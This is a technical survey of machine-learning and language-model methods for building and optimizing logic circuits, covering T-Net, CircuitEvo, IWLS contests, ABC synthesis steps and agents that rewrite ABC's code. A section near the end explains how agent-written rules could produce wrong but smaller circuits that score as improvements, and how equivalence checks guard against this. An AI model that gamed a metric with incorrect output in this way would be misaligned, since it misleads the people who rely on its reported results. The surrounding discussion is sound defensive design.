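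### Repairing the wrong rows

T-Net's circuits were exact for 14 of the 18 functions. The other four had between 1 and 12 wrong output bits, and Wang and colleagues repair such bits one at a time. If the output should be 1 on the input 101 but is 0, the program uses an OR gate to combine the output with the term ab′c, which is 1 only on that input. If the output is wrongly 1, the program uses an AND gate to force it to 0 on that input.

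For the rounded carry, which equals a, the repaired circuit is (a OR a′bc) AND NOT(ab′c′). It takes six gates, while the best carry circuit in the first section takes four. Repairing a wrong bit in a function with n inputs takes up to n gates, n − 1 to recognise the row and one to correct the output. Repairing twelve wrong bits in a 12-input function therefore takes at most 144 gates, and T-Net's circuit for such a function had 445. Wang and colleagues warn that the repair is redundant and unsuitable when there are many errors.

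*Evolving Graph Structured Programs for Circuit Generation with Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four other learning methods on 16 functions. On average, the methods' circuits got between 83.5% and 91.5% of the truth-table bits right. After rule-based repair, the circuits averaged between 635 and 737 gates. Circuits that ABC built directly from the truth table as a sum of products (an OR of ANDs), without a learned model, averaged 539 gates, fewer than those of any of the four methods.

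T-Net makes few enough errors that its circuits are smaller on average than the sum-of-products circuits, with 263 gates compared with 459 across the 18 functions. One standard ABC optimization script reduced the averages to 230 and 366, although T-Net's circuit was 8% larger on one arithmetic function. A much longer search over sequences of ABC commands then reduced the T-Net circuits to about 83 gates, so a large part of the final saving came after generation.

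In *Architect of the Bits World* (2025), a generative model produces a matrix with the probability of each connection in a circuit. Some of these connections may form loops, which a circuit without memory cannot have. Finding the most probable loop-free wiring is NP-hard, so a greedy algorithm picks a good one. This wiring gives gradient descent a better starting point from which to search for a circuit that matches the truth table exactly.

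### Blocking wrong gates during generation

*Circuit Transformer* (2024) uses a network that generates a circuit as a sequence of tokens, each a gate or an input, much as a language model generates text. Before each step, the program removes every token that would make the target function unreachable, and the network chooses among the rest, so the finished circuit needs no repair.

The sequence lists each gate before its two inputs. In this notation, the four-gate carry is

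NAND NAND a b NAND c NAND a′ b′

where each NAND applies to the next two complete expressions. The last three tokens compute a OR b, and the two before them, NAND and c, turn this into NOT(c(a OR b)). The opening NAND combines the result with NOT(ab), which the second, third and fourth tokens compute. An expression with k gates takes 2k + 1 tokens, here nine.

The program starts with a circuit whose output is entirely unknown, and each token fills in part of the circuit. If the sequence so far is NAND NAND a, the inner gate has one known input, a, and the outer gate's second input is still unknown. For each candidate token, the program works out which rows would have a definite output and compares those outputs with the truth table.

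| Next token | Rows (a b c) where the output becomes 1 | Carry on those rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 110, 111 | 1, 1 | allowed |
| c | 101, 111 | 1, 1 | allowed |
| a | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | blocked |
| b′ | 100, 101 | 0, 1 | blocked |
| c′ | 100, 110 | 0, 1 | blocked |
| a′ | none | no conflict | allowed |
| another gate | none | no conflict | allowed |

Writing a′ wastes a gate, because the NAND of a and a′ is always 1, but a correct circuit is still possible. The check guarantees only that the function stays reachable, so the network has to learn which choices lead to small circuits.

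The process cannot reach a dead end. Each unknown part occurs once in the expression and can still become any function of the inputs, so the circuit can be completed as long as no row conflicts with the truth table. The network can still run out of tokens before it finishes, but any circuit it finishes matches the truth table on every row, regardless of how well the network was trained.

The check takes little compute. With eight inputs, a signal's truth table has 256 rows, which fit in four 64-bit machine words. Sequence length is a tighter limit, because the notation repeats shared logic. The carry that uses a XOR b has five gates, but ab occurs in two places, so the sequence has 13 tokens, as many as for a six-gate expression. The program computes the truth table of each finished part and merges parts that match, so the final circuit has five gates, but the network still has to process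 all 13 tokens. *GTAC* (2026), which describes a transformer for approximate circuits, notes that memory use grows with the square of sequence length. Its encoding replaces a repeated part with a reference token and a position, which saves only one token in the carry but far more when the shared part is large.

The Circuit Transformer experiments used functions with eight inputs, sequences of at most 200 tokens and circuits of up to about 30 gates. Training took 75 hours per model on one graphics processor. Its developers have since used the network to rewrite small windows inside larger circuits. The network never has to process the whole circuit, which keeps its function if each new window is equivalent to the one it replaces.

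### Correcting what a language model writes

CircuitEvo, by Bai and colleagues, accepts incorrect circuits from a general language model and corrects them afterwards. It represents a circuit as a short program in which each line defines one AND gate from earlier signals. For each truth table, it first builds ten different correct circuits with ABC by splitting the table on different inputs. It then shows some of these programs to the language model and requests new ones. It uses two kinds of prompt to request a combination of existing circuits and two to request a modification of one circuit. Prompts can also list simple relations between the outputs, such as one output being the inverse of another. Each of the ten rounds makes 40 requests, for a total of 400 candidates per function, and the ten smallest corrected circuits form the next population.

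The correction works one output at a time. Let F be the target function and G the function that the language model's circuit computes. CircuitEvo calculates two more truth tables,

A = F AND NOT G and B = F OR NOT G,

and ABC builds a circuit for each. The corrected output is (G OR A) AND B.

| F | G | A | B | (G OR A) AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
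| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column equals F in every case, so the corrected circuit is correct whatever the language model wrote, though a poor suggestion can make it larger. If the model's circuit always outputs 0, then A equals F, B is always 1, and ABC builds the whole function. Bai and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the finished circuits over all rows, which amounts to an exhaustive check, and every one scored 100%.

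T-Net's repair adds one term for each wrong bit, while ABC synthesizes all the errors of an output together, so neighbouring wrong rows can share gates. The correction can still use more gates than necessary. If the language model writes c(a OR b) for the carry, which is wrong only on input 110, then A is abc′ and the corrected circuit has five gates. Using ab in place of abc′ would save one gate, because c(a OR b) is already 1 on 111 and the correction need not be 0 there. The formula does not take advantage of this, although a later optimization step may remove the extra gate.

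A large and inaccurate draft leads to a large final circuit. CircuitEvo therefore makes shortened versions of each draft by cutting it off after each line, and corrects only the most accurate version. This usually helped, but the circuit for one arithmetic function had 1,178 gates without this step and 1,206 with it.

Bai and colleagues also ran the system without the correction step on eight functions, with circuit size as the only score. The search then favoured small circuits that were wrong for seven of the eight functions, with accuracies from 61% to 86%. For one function, it chose a two-gate circuit that got 70% of the output bits right, while the exact circuit had 139 gates. These results therefore do not measure how accurately a language model writes circuits when correctness is part of the score.

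In the full test, Bai and colleagues ran CircuitEvo on 16 functions with 7 to 16 inputs and 2 to 69 outputs. For each function, they compared its best circuit from three language models with the best from seven other methods, including T-Net. CircuitEvo's circuits were 6.74% smaller on average, or about 6.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo alone. They were larger than the best alternative on two functions and the same size on one. After an ABC optimization script, CircuitEvo's circuits were 11.09% smaller on average, but one was 21% larger than the best alternative.

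The language model accounts for only part of this gain. When Bai and colleagues replaced it with a rule-based genetic program and kept everything else, the circuits for the eight functions were 6.6% larger on average, and less than 2% larger for three of them. The models were small or old by 2026 standards. GPT-4o cost five times as much as GPT-3.5-turbo and produced circuits about 3% smaller on six random-looking functions. The paper does not test whether much stronger models would do better.

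### Size, time and scale

The next table compares the three approaches. Bai and colleagues measured the T-Net and CircuitEvo run times on the same four functions.

| | T-Net | Circuit Transformer | CircuitEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of exactness | training, then repair of single bits | blocked tokens | correction circuits built by ABC |
| Gates added for exactness | up to n per wrong bit, for n inputs | none | depends on the errors in the draft |
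| Most inputs tested | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Largest circuit generated | 636 gates | about 30 gates | 3,184 gates |
| Time | 8 to 32 hours per function | 75 hours of training, then no search per function | 1.2 to 2.0 hours per function |

Wang and colleagues say T-Net generates circuits with up to 1,200 nodes, but that figure is the size of the sum-of-products circuit for the same function. CircuitEvo's largest circuit was only 1.1% smaller than the best alternative. CircuitEvo is the faster of the two systems that search separately for each function, and its use of GPT-3.5-turbo cost at most 45 cents per circuit. Circuit Transformer is trained once for all the functions it later handles, which suits a tool that rewrites thousands of small windows, but it covers far smaller functions.

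All three methods need the complete truth table, so they can generate whole circuits only for functions small enough to tabulate. In a larger circuit, such as a 64-bit adder, they can only rewrite small pieces.

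## Public contests for the smallest circuit

Functions small enough to tabulate suit public contests, because anyone with the truth table can check an entry in seconds. The International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis (IWLS) runs a programming contest in which every team builds circuits for the same functions. Teams have entered hand-designed circuits, conventional synthesis programs, neural networks and, in 2026, AI agents. The 2020 contest, unlike the later ones, gave out only a sample of each truth table.

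### 2020: accuracy on unseen inputs

*Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with ten teams and 100 single-output functions. For each function, the teams received 6,400 random input-output pairs for training and another 6,400 for validation. The organizers scored each team by the average accuracy of its circuits on a further 6,400 pairs per function that the teams had not seen. Circuit size only broke ties, but no circuit could have more than 5,000 AND gates. The functions included single output bits of adders, multipliers and square-root circuits, some with hundreds of inputs, and tasks such as telling two groups of small photographs apart.

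No team could have proved its circuits correct, because a sample of truth-table rows does not determine a function. Even for a function with 16 inputs, 12,800 examples leave at least 52,736 rows unspecified, so at least 2^52,736 functions fit the examples. The organizers knew the true functions but scored only accuracy, so an incorrect circuit could still score well.

One group of functions consisted of the top two output bits of adders up to 256 bits wide. A circuit that adds only the top 20 columns of the 256-bit adder, assuming that no carry enters them, gets the carry out wrong only when a carry does arrive from below and all 20 columns propagate it. A carry arrives for about half of input pairs, and all 20 columns propagate for one pair in 2^20, so the circuit fails on about one pair in two million. It would have a 99.7% chance of getting all 6,400 test pairs right. An equivalence checker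 would reject it, since it is wrong on about 2^491 input pairs.

The contest therefore rewarded predicting missing truth-table rows accurately. The winners, from Tokyo and Berkeley, averaged 88.69% accuracy with 2,518 gates per circuit, and the runners-up averaged 87.50% with 1,167. A team from Utah averaged 80.25% with 140 gates. Rai and colleagues also picked the best circuit for each function from all the entries. These averaged 91% accuracy with 1,141 gates, or just under 90% with 537, so accepting about one percentage point less accuracy halved the size. For several functions, even the best entry's accuracy was close to 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

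The organizers wanted methods that work on any function, so they had tried to discourage teams from working out what the functions were. The winning team nevertheless called identifying them its most important method. By sorting the examples, its members recognised adders, multipliers and square-root circuits on which all their learning methods had failed. They could do this because the bits of each number were listed in order.

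Learning programs also benefited from the order of the inputs. The winners later tested another team's decision tree, which had learned the second-highest output bit of the adders with more than 90% accuracy. When they shuffled the inputs of the 16-bit adder, the tree's accuracy fell to 59% on average. The tree had been breaking ties between inputs by choosing the last one, which happened to be the top bit of one of the numbers.

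### 2022 and 2023: complete truth tables

For its contest, IWLS (2022) published complete truth tables for 100 functions and ranked teams by how few AND gates their circuits used. Circuits had to match these tables exactly, so teams could no longer trade accuracy for size. The organizers also shuffled the inputs of many functions and left out some outputs of the arithmetic ones, which makes the functions harder to recognise.

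Seven teams took part. The Swiss university EPFL won with a score of 9,388, ahead of Berkeley with 9,117 and the Technical University of Vienna with 8,320. The functions included majority votes, sorting circuits and 32 "neurons", small pieces of a neural network that each have 12 inputs and three outputs.

Google DeepMind took first place in 2023 with the circuit neural networks and simulated annealing from the previous section, producing the best circuits on 82% of the problems. The company also used AlphaZero, its game-playing program, to improve the designs by treating each design as a game. Others could confirm that the circuits were correct without understanding the method or seeing its code.

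A complete truth table can show that a circuit is correct but not that it is the smallest possible. According to *Cirbo* (Averkov, Belova and colleagues, 2024), proving that a given function with 10 inputs has no circuit of 40 gates is infeasible in practice because the number of possible circuits grows too fast. A contest can only identify the smallest circuit found so far, and the following year's results showed how much room for improvement remained.

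### 2024: the same functions, much smaller circuits

The 2024 contest reused the functions from 2023. It had one category for AIGs and one for XAIGs, in which an XOR counts as a single gate, so a full adder takes five gates instead of seven. Averkov and colleagues won with their open-source program Cirbo. Their circuits were on average 12% smaller than the smallest submitted in 2023. The table gives gate counts for eight functions that they selected.

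| Function | AIG, best of 2023 | AIG, Cirbo 2024 | XAIG, best of 2023 | XAIG, Cirbo 2024 | XAIG reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a division (modulo8) | 1,182 | 250 | 1,158 | 190 | 83.6% |
| Square of a 12-bit number | 1,319 | 476 | 1,284 | 324 | 74.8% |
| Quotient of a division (div8) | 317 | 176 | 306 | 142 | 53.6% |
| Square root of a 16-bit number | 239 | 176 | 226 | 136 | 39.8% |
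| Sorting 15 bits | 114 | 96 | 114 | 73 | 36.0% |
| Majority of 15 bits | 68 | 68 | 68 | 48 | 29.4% |
| A neuron (ex20) | 653 | 588 | 644 | 587 | 8.9% |
| A control function (ex25) | 1,381 | 1,340 | 1,381 | 1,339 | 3.0% |

The largest gains came from arithmetic, where the team knew the function and could start from a known algorithm. For division, it started from long division, which finds the quotient one bit at a time. Each step checks whether the shifted divisor is no larger than the remainder and, if so, subtracts it. One chain of full adders does both, because its last carry gives the result of the comparison and its sum bits give the difference.

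The majority function also becomes easy once someone has recognised it. At least 8 of 15 bits are 1 exactly when the number of 1s, written as a four-digit binary number, starts with 1. Cirbo's circuit for the whole count uses 51 XAIG gates. Removing the gates that serve only the other three digits leaves a majority circuit of 48 gates. The best circuit of 2023 had 68.

Cirbo then shrinks the circuit by using a SAT solver to find smaller replacements for small pieces of it. The solver looks for a way to wire a fixed number of gates to match a piece's truth table, though the replacement may differ from the piece on combinations of signals that never occur in the full circuit. A satisfying assignment describes the smaller circuit, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no circuit of that size exists for the piece. Two full adders and a half adder can count the ones among five bits with 12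 gates, and this step reduces the circuit to 11. For the smallest pieces, Cirbo looks up a replacement in a database that covers about 2.8 million functions, and most of the circuits in it are provably minimal.

These searches achieved much less on functions the team could not interpret. Averkov and colleagues improved about half of the neuron circuits by repeatedly applying their own program, ABC and another minimizer. Four of the five improved neurons they list shrank by only about 1%. The 12% average therefore combines large gains from recognising a function with small ones from searching longer, and it is weak evidence of how Cirbo's search compares with DeepMind's on functions neither team understands.

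### 2025 and 2026: working out what the table computes

In 2025 the contest grew to 200 functions. The third-place team describes its methods in *IWLS 2025 Competition on Boolean Circuit Synthesis* and plans to release its code as part of Cirbo. The team drew a picture for each output by splitting the input bits into two numbers, i and j, and colouring the pixel at (i, j) according to the output. The picture for the lowest bit of a sum is a checkerboard, because the bit is 1 when exactly one of the two numbers is odd. The team could identify some functions at once from their pictures but got only partial hints about others. It also found that ABC can keep improving a circuit after many runs without progress, in one case after more than 4,500 calls. Other minimizers reduced some circuits by 40%.

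*AI-Assisted AIG Optimization for IWLS 2026 Programming Contest* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by a team from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which used AI agents to identify the functions. An agent studies a truth table and writes a high-level description of what it might compute. A program compares the description with the table, and the agent tries again if they differ. The team identified 80 of the 100 functions as familiar arithmetic, such as the sine or square root of a 16-bit floating-point number, conversions between number formats, and small multipliers and dividers. It found rules for the other 20 as well, but sorted them into families labelled "unknown".

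A description must match its table exactly, including details that a textbook definition leaves out. One of the tables gives the sine of a number in half precision (one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits). In this contest, numbers too small for the format's normal range count as zero. A description that computed the sine perfectly but kept these tiny numbers would be wrong on all 2,046 such inputs, about 3% of the table's 65,536 rows.

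Once a description passes, an agent rewrites it as several different Verilog programs. Each must pass what the team calls a simulation-based equivalence check, and a synthesis program converts those that pass into AIGs. The next table gives the AIG sizes for two functions before further optimization. The tangent uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits than half precision.

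| Function | How the Verilog computes it | Levels | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, half precision | reduces the angle to a quarter of the wave, then corrects | 114 | 174,563 |
| Sine, half precision | handles the sign separately, then uses a shared decision diagram | 29 | 46,265 |
| Sine, half precision | treats small, middle and large inputs separately | 66 | 44,043 |
| Tangent, bfloat16 | stores the irregular part as a dictionary | 48 | 37,795 |
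| Tangent, bfloat16 | copies small inputs to the output and uses a decision diagram for the rest | 33 | 48,645 |
| Tangent, bfloat16 | copies small inputs to the output and lists the rest directly | 27 | 34,869 |

Of the three sine versions, the one closest to a textbook calculation is the worst in both gates and levels, with almost four times as many gates as the smallest. Of the other two, one has 5% fewer gates and the other has fewer than half as many levels, so both are on the Pareto front of the three. Splitting the input into ranges helps because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle, so the circuit can copy its input over that range. For the tangent, one version is both the smallest and the fastest. All versions of a function compute the same table, so the differences come entirely from how the agent wrote the Verilog.

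Tang and colleagues do not state whether their simulation covered every input. It could have, since simulating even the 174,563-gate sine circuit on all 65,536 rows of its truth table takes less than a second. Even if they simulated only a sample, checking a submitted circuit against the complete truth table would expose any error.

The team then improves its pool of circuits with an evolutionary search over the commands of synthesis programs. It also combines circuits for the same function by swapping the gates that produce equal signals, for example to speed up the slowest path. The published slides give no final sizes or ranking, so they are better evidence that agents can find correct descriptions than that the circuits beat those of other teams.

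Tang and colleagues also report fixing "non-equivalence bugs" in mockturtle, an open-source logic synthesis library from EPFL that they used for their entry. In these cases, the library returned a circuit with a different function from the one it received. They do not say how many bugs they found or which commands were affected. Several of the adder and multiplier projects apparently relied on unchecked netlists, and although they used other synthesis tools, the bugs show that the risk is more than theoretical. A hand-written optimizer that is supposed to preserve a circuit's function can also change it, so its output needs the same check as a neural network's.

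### The EPFL record table

Since 2015, EPFL has kept a public list of records for a fixed set of circuits, and anyone can compete. The set originally contained 23 circuits: ten arithmetic ones, ten from control logic and similar uses, and three with more than ten million gates each. EPFL made the starting versions deliberately inefficient to leave optimization programs room to improve them. The records are for versions built from six-input look-up tables, each of which stores one output bit for each of the 64 input combinations. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, use look-up tables as their basic parts. EPFL keeps separate records for the fewest look-up tables and the fewest levels.

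Under the rules on EPFL's project page, any researcher may submit a circuit by email but must explain the method behind it. The organizers run combinational equivalence checking and verify that the circuit improves on the record. If it passes, they publish it with the author's name and affiliation "as symbolic recognition". EPFL set 15 May as the deadline for the 2026 round.

The adder has 256 inputs and one of the control circuits has 1,204, which is too many to test every input combination, so the organizers need a proof of equivalence. That proof may be hard to get for the 64-bit multiplier, and the rules do not mention what happens if a check is inconclusive.

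In *Area-Oriented Resubstitution For Networks of Look-Up Tables*, Costamagna, Tempia Calvino and colleagues improved 11 of the 23 best results. Their program tries to compute a signal from other signals already in the circuit, so that it can delete the gates that only the old version needed. This is possible exactly when, for every two inputs on which the signal differs, at least one of the chosen signals differs too. For example, a full adder's carry cannot be computed from the two signals a XOR b and c. Both are 0 on the inputs 000 and 110, but the carry is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. Adding a is enough, because the carry equals c when a XOR b is 1 and equals a otherwise.

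A large circuit has too many pairs of inputs to test this condition on all of them, so the program tests it on a sample and uses a SAT solver to verify each replacement. If the sample contained only 000, 011, 101 and 111, the carry would match c on every input, and the solver would reject the replacement by finding a counterexample such as 110. Earlier programs also used the solver to find the replacements, which took so much computation that they could consider only small parts of the circuit at a time. By using simulation for the search, Costamagna and colleagues could examine more candidates, and their optimization flow produced circuits 3.46% smaller than the same flow with the older method.

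## Learning which synthesis steps to run, and agents that rewrite the steps

Synthesis programs shrink a circuit with a handful of standard steps, including resubstitution, which set 11 records in the EPFL table. Each step makes many small replacements, none of which should change the circuit's function. Researchers first used machine learning to decide which steps to run, in what order and on which gates. If the steps are sound, a bad decision wastes time or area but can't make the circuit wrong. In 2026 two NVIDIA researchers had language-model agents rewrite the steps' source code. Because an agent's mistake can produce wrong circuits, they ran an equivalence check after each edit, before evaluating it.

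### Rewriting, refactoring and resubstitution

*DAG-Aware AIG Rewriting* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and Brayton, 2006) describes the rewriting step in ABC. The program visits the AND gates of an AIG from inputs to outputs. For each gate, it lists the cuts of up to four signals, computes the gate's 16-bit truth table over each cut, and looks that function up in a precomputed table of small circuits. The gain of each candidate circuit is the number of gates it would make unused minus the number it would add. Gates already used elsewhere in the circuit don't count as added. The program makes the replacement with the largest gain, as long as the gain is positive and the number of levels does not rise.

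The same replacement can therefore reduce the gate count in one circuit and increase it in another. For example, the full adder's carry, ab OR c(a XOR b), uses five AND gates and can be replaced by ab OR c(a OR b), which uses four. In a circuit that needs only the carry, the replacement frees all five gates and adds four, for a gain of 1. In a full adder, the sum bit still uses four of the five gates, so the replacement frees only the carry's last gate and adds two. The gain is −1, and the program keeps the original carry.

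If the table entry is correct, a replacement preserves the circuit's function, because the new gates compute the same function of the same cut signals and later gates receive the same values as before. The table can be small because the 65,536 functions of four inputs fall into only 222 classes when functions that differ only by reordering inputs, inverting inputs or inverting the output are grouped together. Mishchenko and colleagues found only about 100 of these classes more than once in their benchmark circuits, and about 40 led to improvements.

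Refactoring works on larger pieces. It computes one large cut for each gate, writes the gate's function as a factored formula, and keeps the new version if it needs no more gates than the old one. For example, it can replace ab OR ac, which takes three AND gates, with a(b OR c), which takes two. Resubstitution, described in the previous section, reuses signals already in the circuit. If a circuit already contains ab and a OR b, resubstitution can compute a XOR b as (a OR b) AND NOT ab, which adds one gate instead of three. Balancing reduces the number of levels, for example by turning a(b(cd)), which has three, into (ab)(cd), which has two.

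Engineers run these steps many times in a fixed order. ABC's standard script, resyn2, makes ten passes over the circuit, alternating balancing with rewriting and refactoring. Its later passes also accept replacements with zero gain, which save nothing themselves but can make later savings possible. In the 2006 tests, a second rewriting pass saved 18% as many gates as the first when both passes accepted zero-gain replacements, and 11% when neither did. Mishchenko and colleagues verified the resulting netlists with ABC's SAT-based equivalence checker. Lin notes that even a repeated sequence like resyn2 easily gets stuck at a local minimum, because all its steps aim only to reduce area. Running the steps in a different order can lead to a different minimum.

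### Learning a recipe

A sequence of synthesis steps is called a recipe. If each of ten steps can be any of seven ABC commands, there are 7^10, or about 282 million, possible recipes. (*Retrieval-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Boolean Circuit Minimization*, by Chowdhury, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), misprints this as 10^7.) A single synthesis run can take over ten minutes, so nobody can try them all. Chowdhury and colleagues allowed each method they compared 100 runs per circuit.

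They started with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Lai and colleagues used for adders and multipliers. When the search chooses a next step, it adds a bonus U to the scores of steps it has seldom tried. A neural network trained on other circuits can guide the search by estimating a probability π for each next step, and the search multiplies U by π. The training set had 23 circuits and the test set had 20 different ones.

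This guidance did no better than plain search on 11 of the 20 test circuits. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the variety of circuits, which range from 100 to 46,000 gates and differ greatly in structure. On a circuit unlike any in the training set, the network steers the search towards steps that suited other designs.

Their system, ABC-RL, multiplies the bonus by π^(1−α) instead. If α is 0, the network has its full influence, and if α is 1, the factor equals 1 and the search ignores the network. The value depends on the distance d between the new circuit and the most similar training circuit, which the program measures on numerical summaries that the network itself computes:

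α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − δ)/T))

Chowdhury and colleagues used a third set of circuits to choose the threshold δ = 0.007 and the temperature T = 100. With these values, the printed formula gives an α between 0.50 and 0.505 for every possible distance, so it would hardly distinguish familiar circuits from new ones. The software may multiply by T instead of dividing. If it does not, most of the benefit comes from halving the network's influence everywhere.

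The table gives the reduction in area-delay product relative to resyn2 for five of the test circuits and for the average.

| Circuit | Plain tree search | With the trained network | ABC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divider | 46.0% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Barrel shifter | 25.4% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Squarer | 10.7% | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| c7552 | 20.5% | 16.8% | 21.1% |
| pair | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Average of all 20 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 25.3% |

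ABC-RL matched or beat plain search on every test circuit and reached plain search's best result in about a quarter of the time. Training took nine days, mostly spent running ABC. On the circuit called pair, following the network unchecked lost five percentage points.

### Guided random search

A predictor can help choose synthesis steps without being very accurate. In *The Art of Beating the Odds with Predictor-Guided Random Design Space Exploration*, Arnold, Bouvier and colleagues at Huawei (2025) optimized majority-inverter graphs (MIGs), in which each gate outputs the majority of three inputs, so a full adder's carry takes a single gate. An earlier program picked each step at random from 30 options in the mockturtle library. The new program predicts the circuit's size after each option and turns the predictions into probabilities, so it favors promising steps but sometimes takes others.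 It also runs several chains of steps in parallel and periodically restarts all of them from the best circuit found so far.

The simplest predictor scores each option by the average change in size it produced in the training data, regardless of the circuit. On a small control circuit, this reached a target of 365 transistors 5.5 times as fast as random choice. A small neural network predicted more accurately but was hardly faster, at 5.7 times, and its smallest circuit had 348 transistors, against 344 for the simple averages. Restarting from the best circuit raised the simple predictor's speed-up to 10.6 times and lowered its minimum to 340 transistors. Choosing two steps at a time gave up to 14 times the speed for a harder target. The smallest circuit in the paper, with 334 transistors, was found by choosing steps uniformly at random with restarts, after trying a wide range of chain lengths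 and numbers of parallel chains.

On the 20 smaller EPFL circuits, the method beat the earlier random search on 12, tied on two and lost on six. Its best result, a circuit for the maximum of several numbers, had 20.9% fewer MIG gates, while its worst, the square root, had 59% more. All six losses were on arithmetic circuits, most of them large. One step can take as long as 21 minutes on a large design, and Arnold and colleagues had not yet applied the full method to designs of that size. The circuits also need an equivalence check, which no predictor can replace, because contestants have found bugs in mockturtle that change a circuit's function.

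### Skipping gates that will not improve

Most gates that a synthesis step visits give no improvement, so a program can save time by skipping them. In *A Graph Enhanced Symbolic Discovery Framework for Efficient Logic Optimization*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called CMO that learns a formula to score the gates, so that the step tries only those with the highest scores. They tested it on Mfs2, one of ABC's slowest steps.

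A graph neural network scores gates well but runs slowly on ordinary processors. On sixteen, one of the largest circuits in the EPFL set, its scoring took 1,378 seconds, while the learned formula took four. CMO finds the formula with a tree search that combines a gate's features, such as its level, using arithmetic operations, logarithms, exponentials, sines and cosines. It rates each candidate on how well it matches both the true labels and the neural network's scores, and penalizes length. A separate Boolean formula handles features of the gate's function, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two formulas' outputs.

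Bai and colleagues measured recall, the share of improvable gates that the selection includes. Recall ranged from 72% to 100% on 12 test circuits not used to train the formulas. The recall of an older, hand-designed formula fell to 10% on the two largest circuits. The synthesis step leaves missed gates unchanged and spends a little extra time on selected gates that cannot be improved.

On the circuit sixteen, trying only half the gates cut the run from about 22 hours to 9, and the result had 1,098 more gates out of six million. The average time saving over six circuits was 44%. Running the pruned step twice, on 40% of the gates each time, gave 9.7% fewer gates on sixteen than one full run and took 41% less time. Part of the reduction in gates comes from making two passes instead of one.

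### Agents that edit the steps

A learner that chooses among fixed steps can do no better than those steps allow. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, presented at the Design Automation Conference in July, Yu and Ren (2026) had language-model agents change the steps themselves. (EDA, electronic design automation, is chip design software.) Yu and Ren's copy of ABC has 1.2 million lines of C in over 4,000 files. By comparison, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had rewritten functions of a few hundred lines, and SATLUTION, from Yu and Ren's group, rewrites SAT solvers of tens of thousands of lines.

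Before the first cycle, an agent surveyed existing research code and picked parts to build on. The main ones were FlowTune, a program inside ABC that searches for good recipes, and orchestration, which chooses at each gate between rewriting, refactoring and resubstitution. Yu and Ren wrote a tutorial on how to add functions and commands to ABC, and the agent summarized the code base. After that, people were to intervene only if more than ten attempts in a row failed.

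A planning agent directs three coding agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each coding agent has its own directory.

| Agent | Directory | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | src/opt/flowtune | how ABC selects and orders steps, and when it stops |
| Mapper | src/map/mapper | how ABC chooses library cells to implement the AIG |
| Logic minimization | src/base/abci | rewriting, refactoring, resubstitution and orchestration |

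At the start of each cycle, the planning agent studies the measurements and code changes from the previous cycle and decides which part of ABC to change next. The coding agent for that part then edits the source. It adds its changes as new commands, such as a numbered version of rewriting, so ABC's original commands stay available. The system then compiles the whole program. If compilation fails, the coding agent receives the error messages and tries again until it succeeds.

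The new ABC then optimizes the benchmark circuits, and ABC's cec and dsat commands check whether each result is equivalent to its original. A mismatch ends the cycle immediately, before that version's quality is measured, and the planning agent receives the failure as feedback.

If every benchmark passes, 87 machines measure quality in parallel. They run each circuit through eight synthesis flows that use a 7-nanometre cell library and include buffering, gate sizing and timing analysis. The main targets are the final area and the slack on the slowest path, which is the time by which that path meets or misses its deadline. The planning agent also receives intermediate numbers such as AIG size and depth, which help it locate the cause of a change. A full cycle of checks and flows takes two to three hours.

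The system adds improvements to the best version so far, which Yu and Ren call the champion, and rolls back the affected part when a change makes results worse. The planning agent may keep a mixed result, such as a mapper change that lowers depth but adds some area, if it expects the change to combine well with others. It may also propose relaxing a rule on what agents can edit if that rule keeps blocking useful changes, subject to global safety constraints that Yu and Ren do not list.

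### Wrong circuits that look like improvements

Yu and Ren placed the check before the measurement because a wrong rewriting rule can corrupt the netlist. The corrupted netlist may well be smaller and faster, which would falsely count as an improvement.

For example, suppose an agent's new rule replaces the carry ab OR c(a OR b) with c(a OR b). In a circuit that needs only the carry, the number of AND gates falls from four to two and the number of levels from three to two. A program that measures only area and delay would record a large gain and keep the rule. The next cycle would build on it, and more rules of the same type would raise the score further. CircuitEvo's trial without its correction step had the same result. An equivalence check would reject the rule if a benchmark contains a carry of this form.

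Checking early also saves money. Yu and Ren report that more than 90% of the tokens (the units of text model providers charge for) went to functionally valid versions of the code. They cite their SATLUTION work, where incorrect versions wasted many model calls and caused repeated rollbacks.

### What the agents gained

Yu and Ren tested every combination of evolved and original parts. The table's scores are averages that correspond to area-delay product, and lower is better. The baseline, ABC with the existing research code built in, scores 1.00.

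| Parts that the agents evolved | Score |
|---|---|
| None, plain ABC | 1.21 |
| None, integrated baseline | 1.00 |
| Mapper | 0.988 |
| Flow | 0.962 |
| Logic minimization | 0.957 |
| Logic minimization and mapper | 0.942 |
| Flow and mapper | 0.939 |
| Flow and logic minimization | 0.924 |
| All three | 0.917 |

The agents account for the reduction from 1.00 to 0.917, or 8.3%. The larger reduction, 17% from 1.21 to 1.00, came from combining research code that people had already written. If the separate effects of the three evolved parts multiplied, the total would be 0.910 rather than 0.917, so their effects overlap slightly. Evolving the mapper adds less than 1% once the other two parts have been evolved.

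The score also comes from the same benchmarks that guided the evolution, and Yu and Ren report no test on other circuits. Some of the 8.3% may therefore reflect tuning to those benchmarks. Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, tested on 20 circuits outside the training set.

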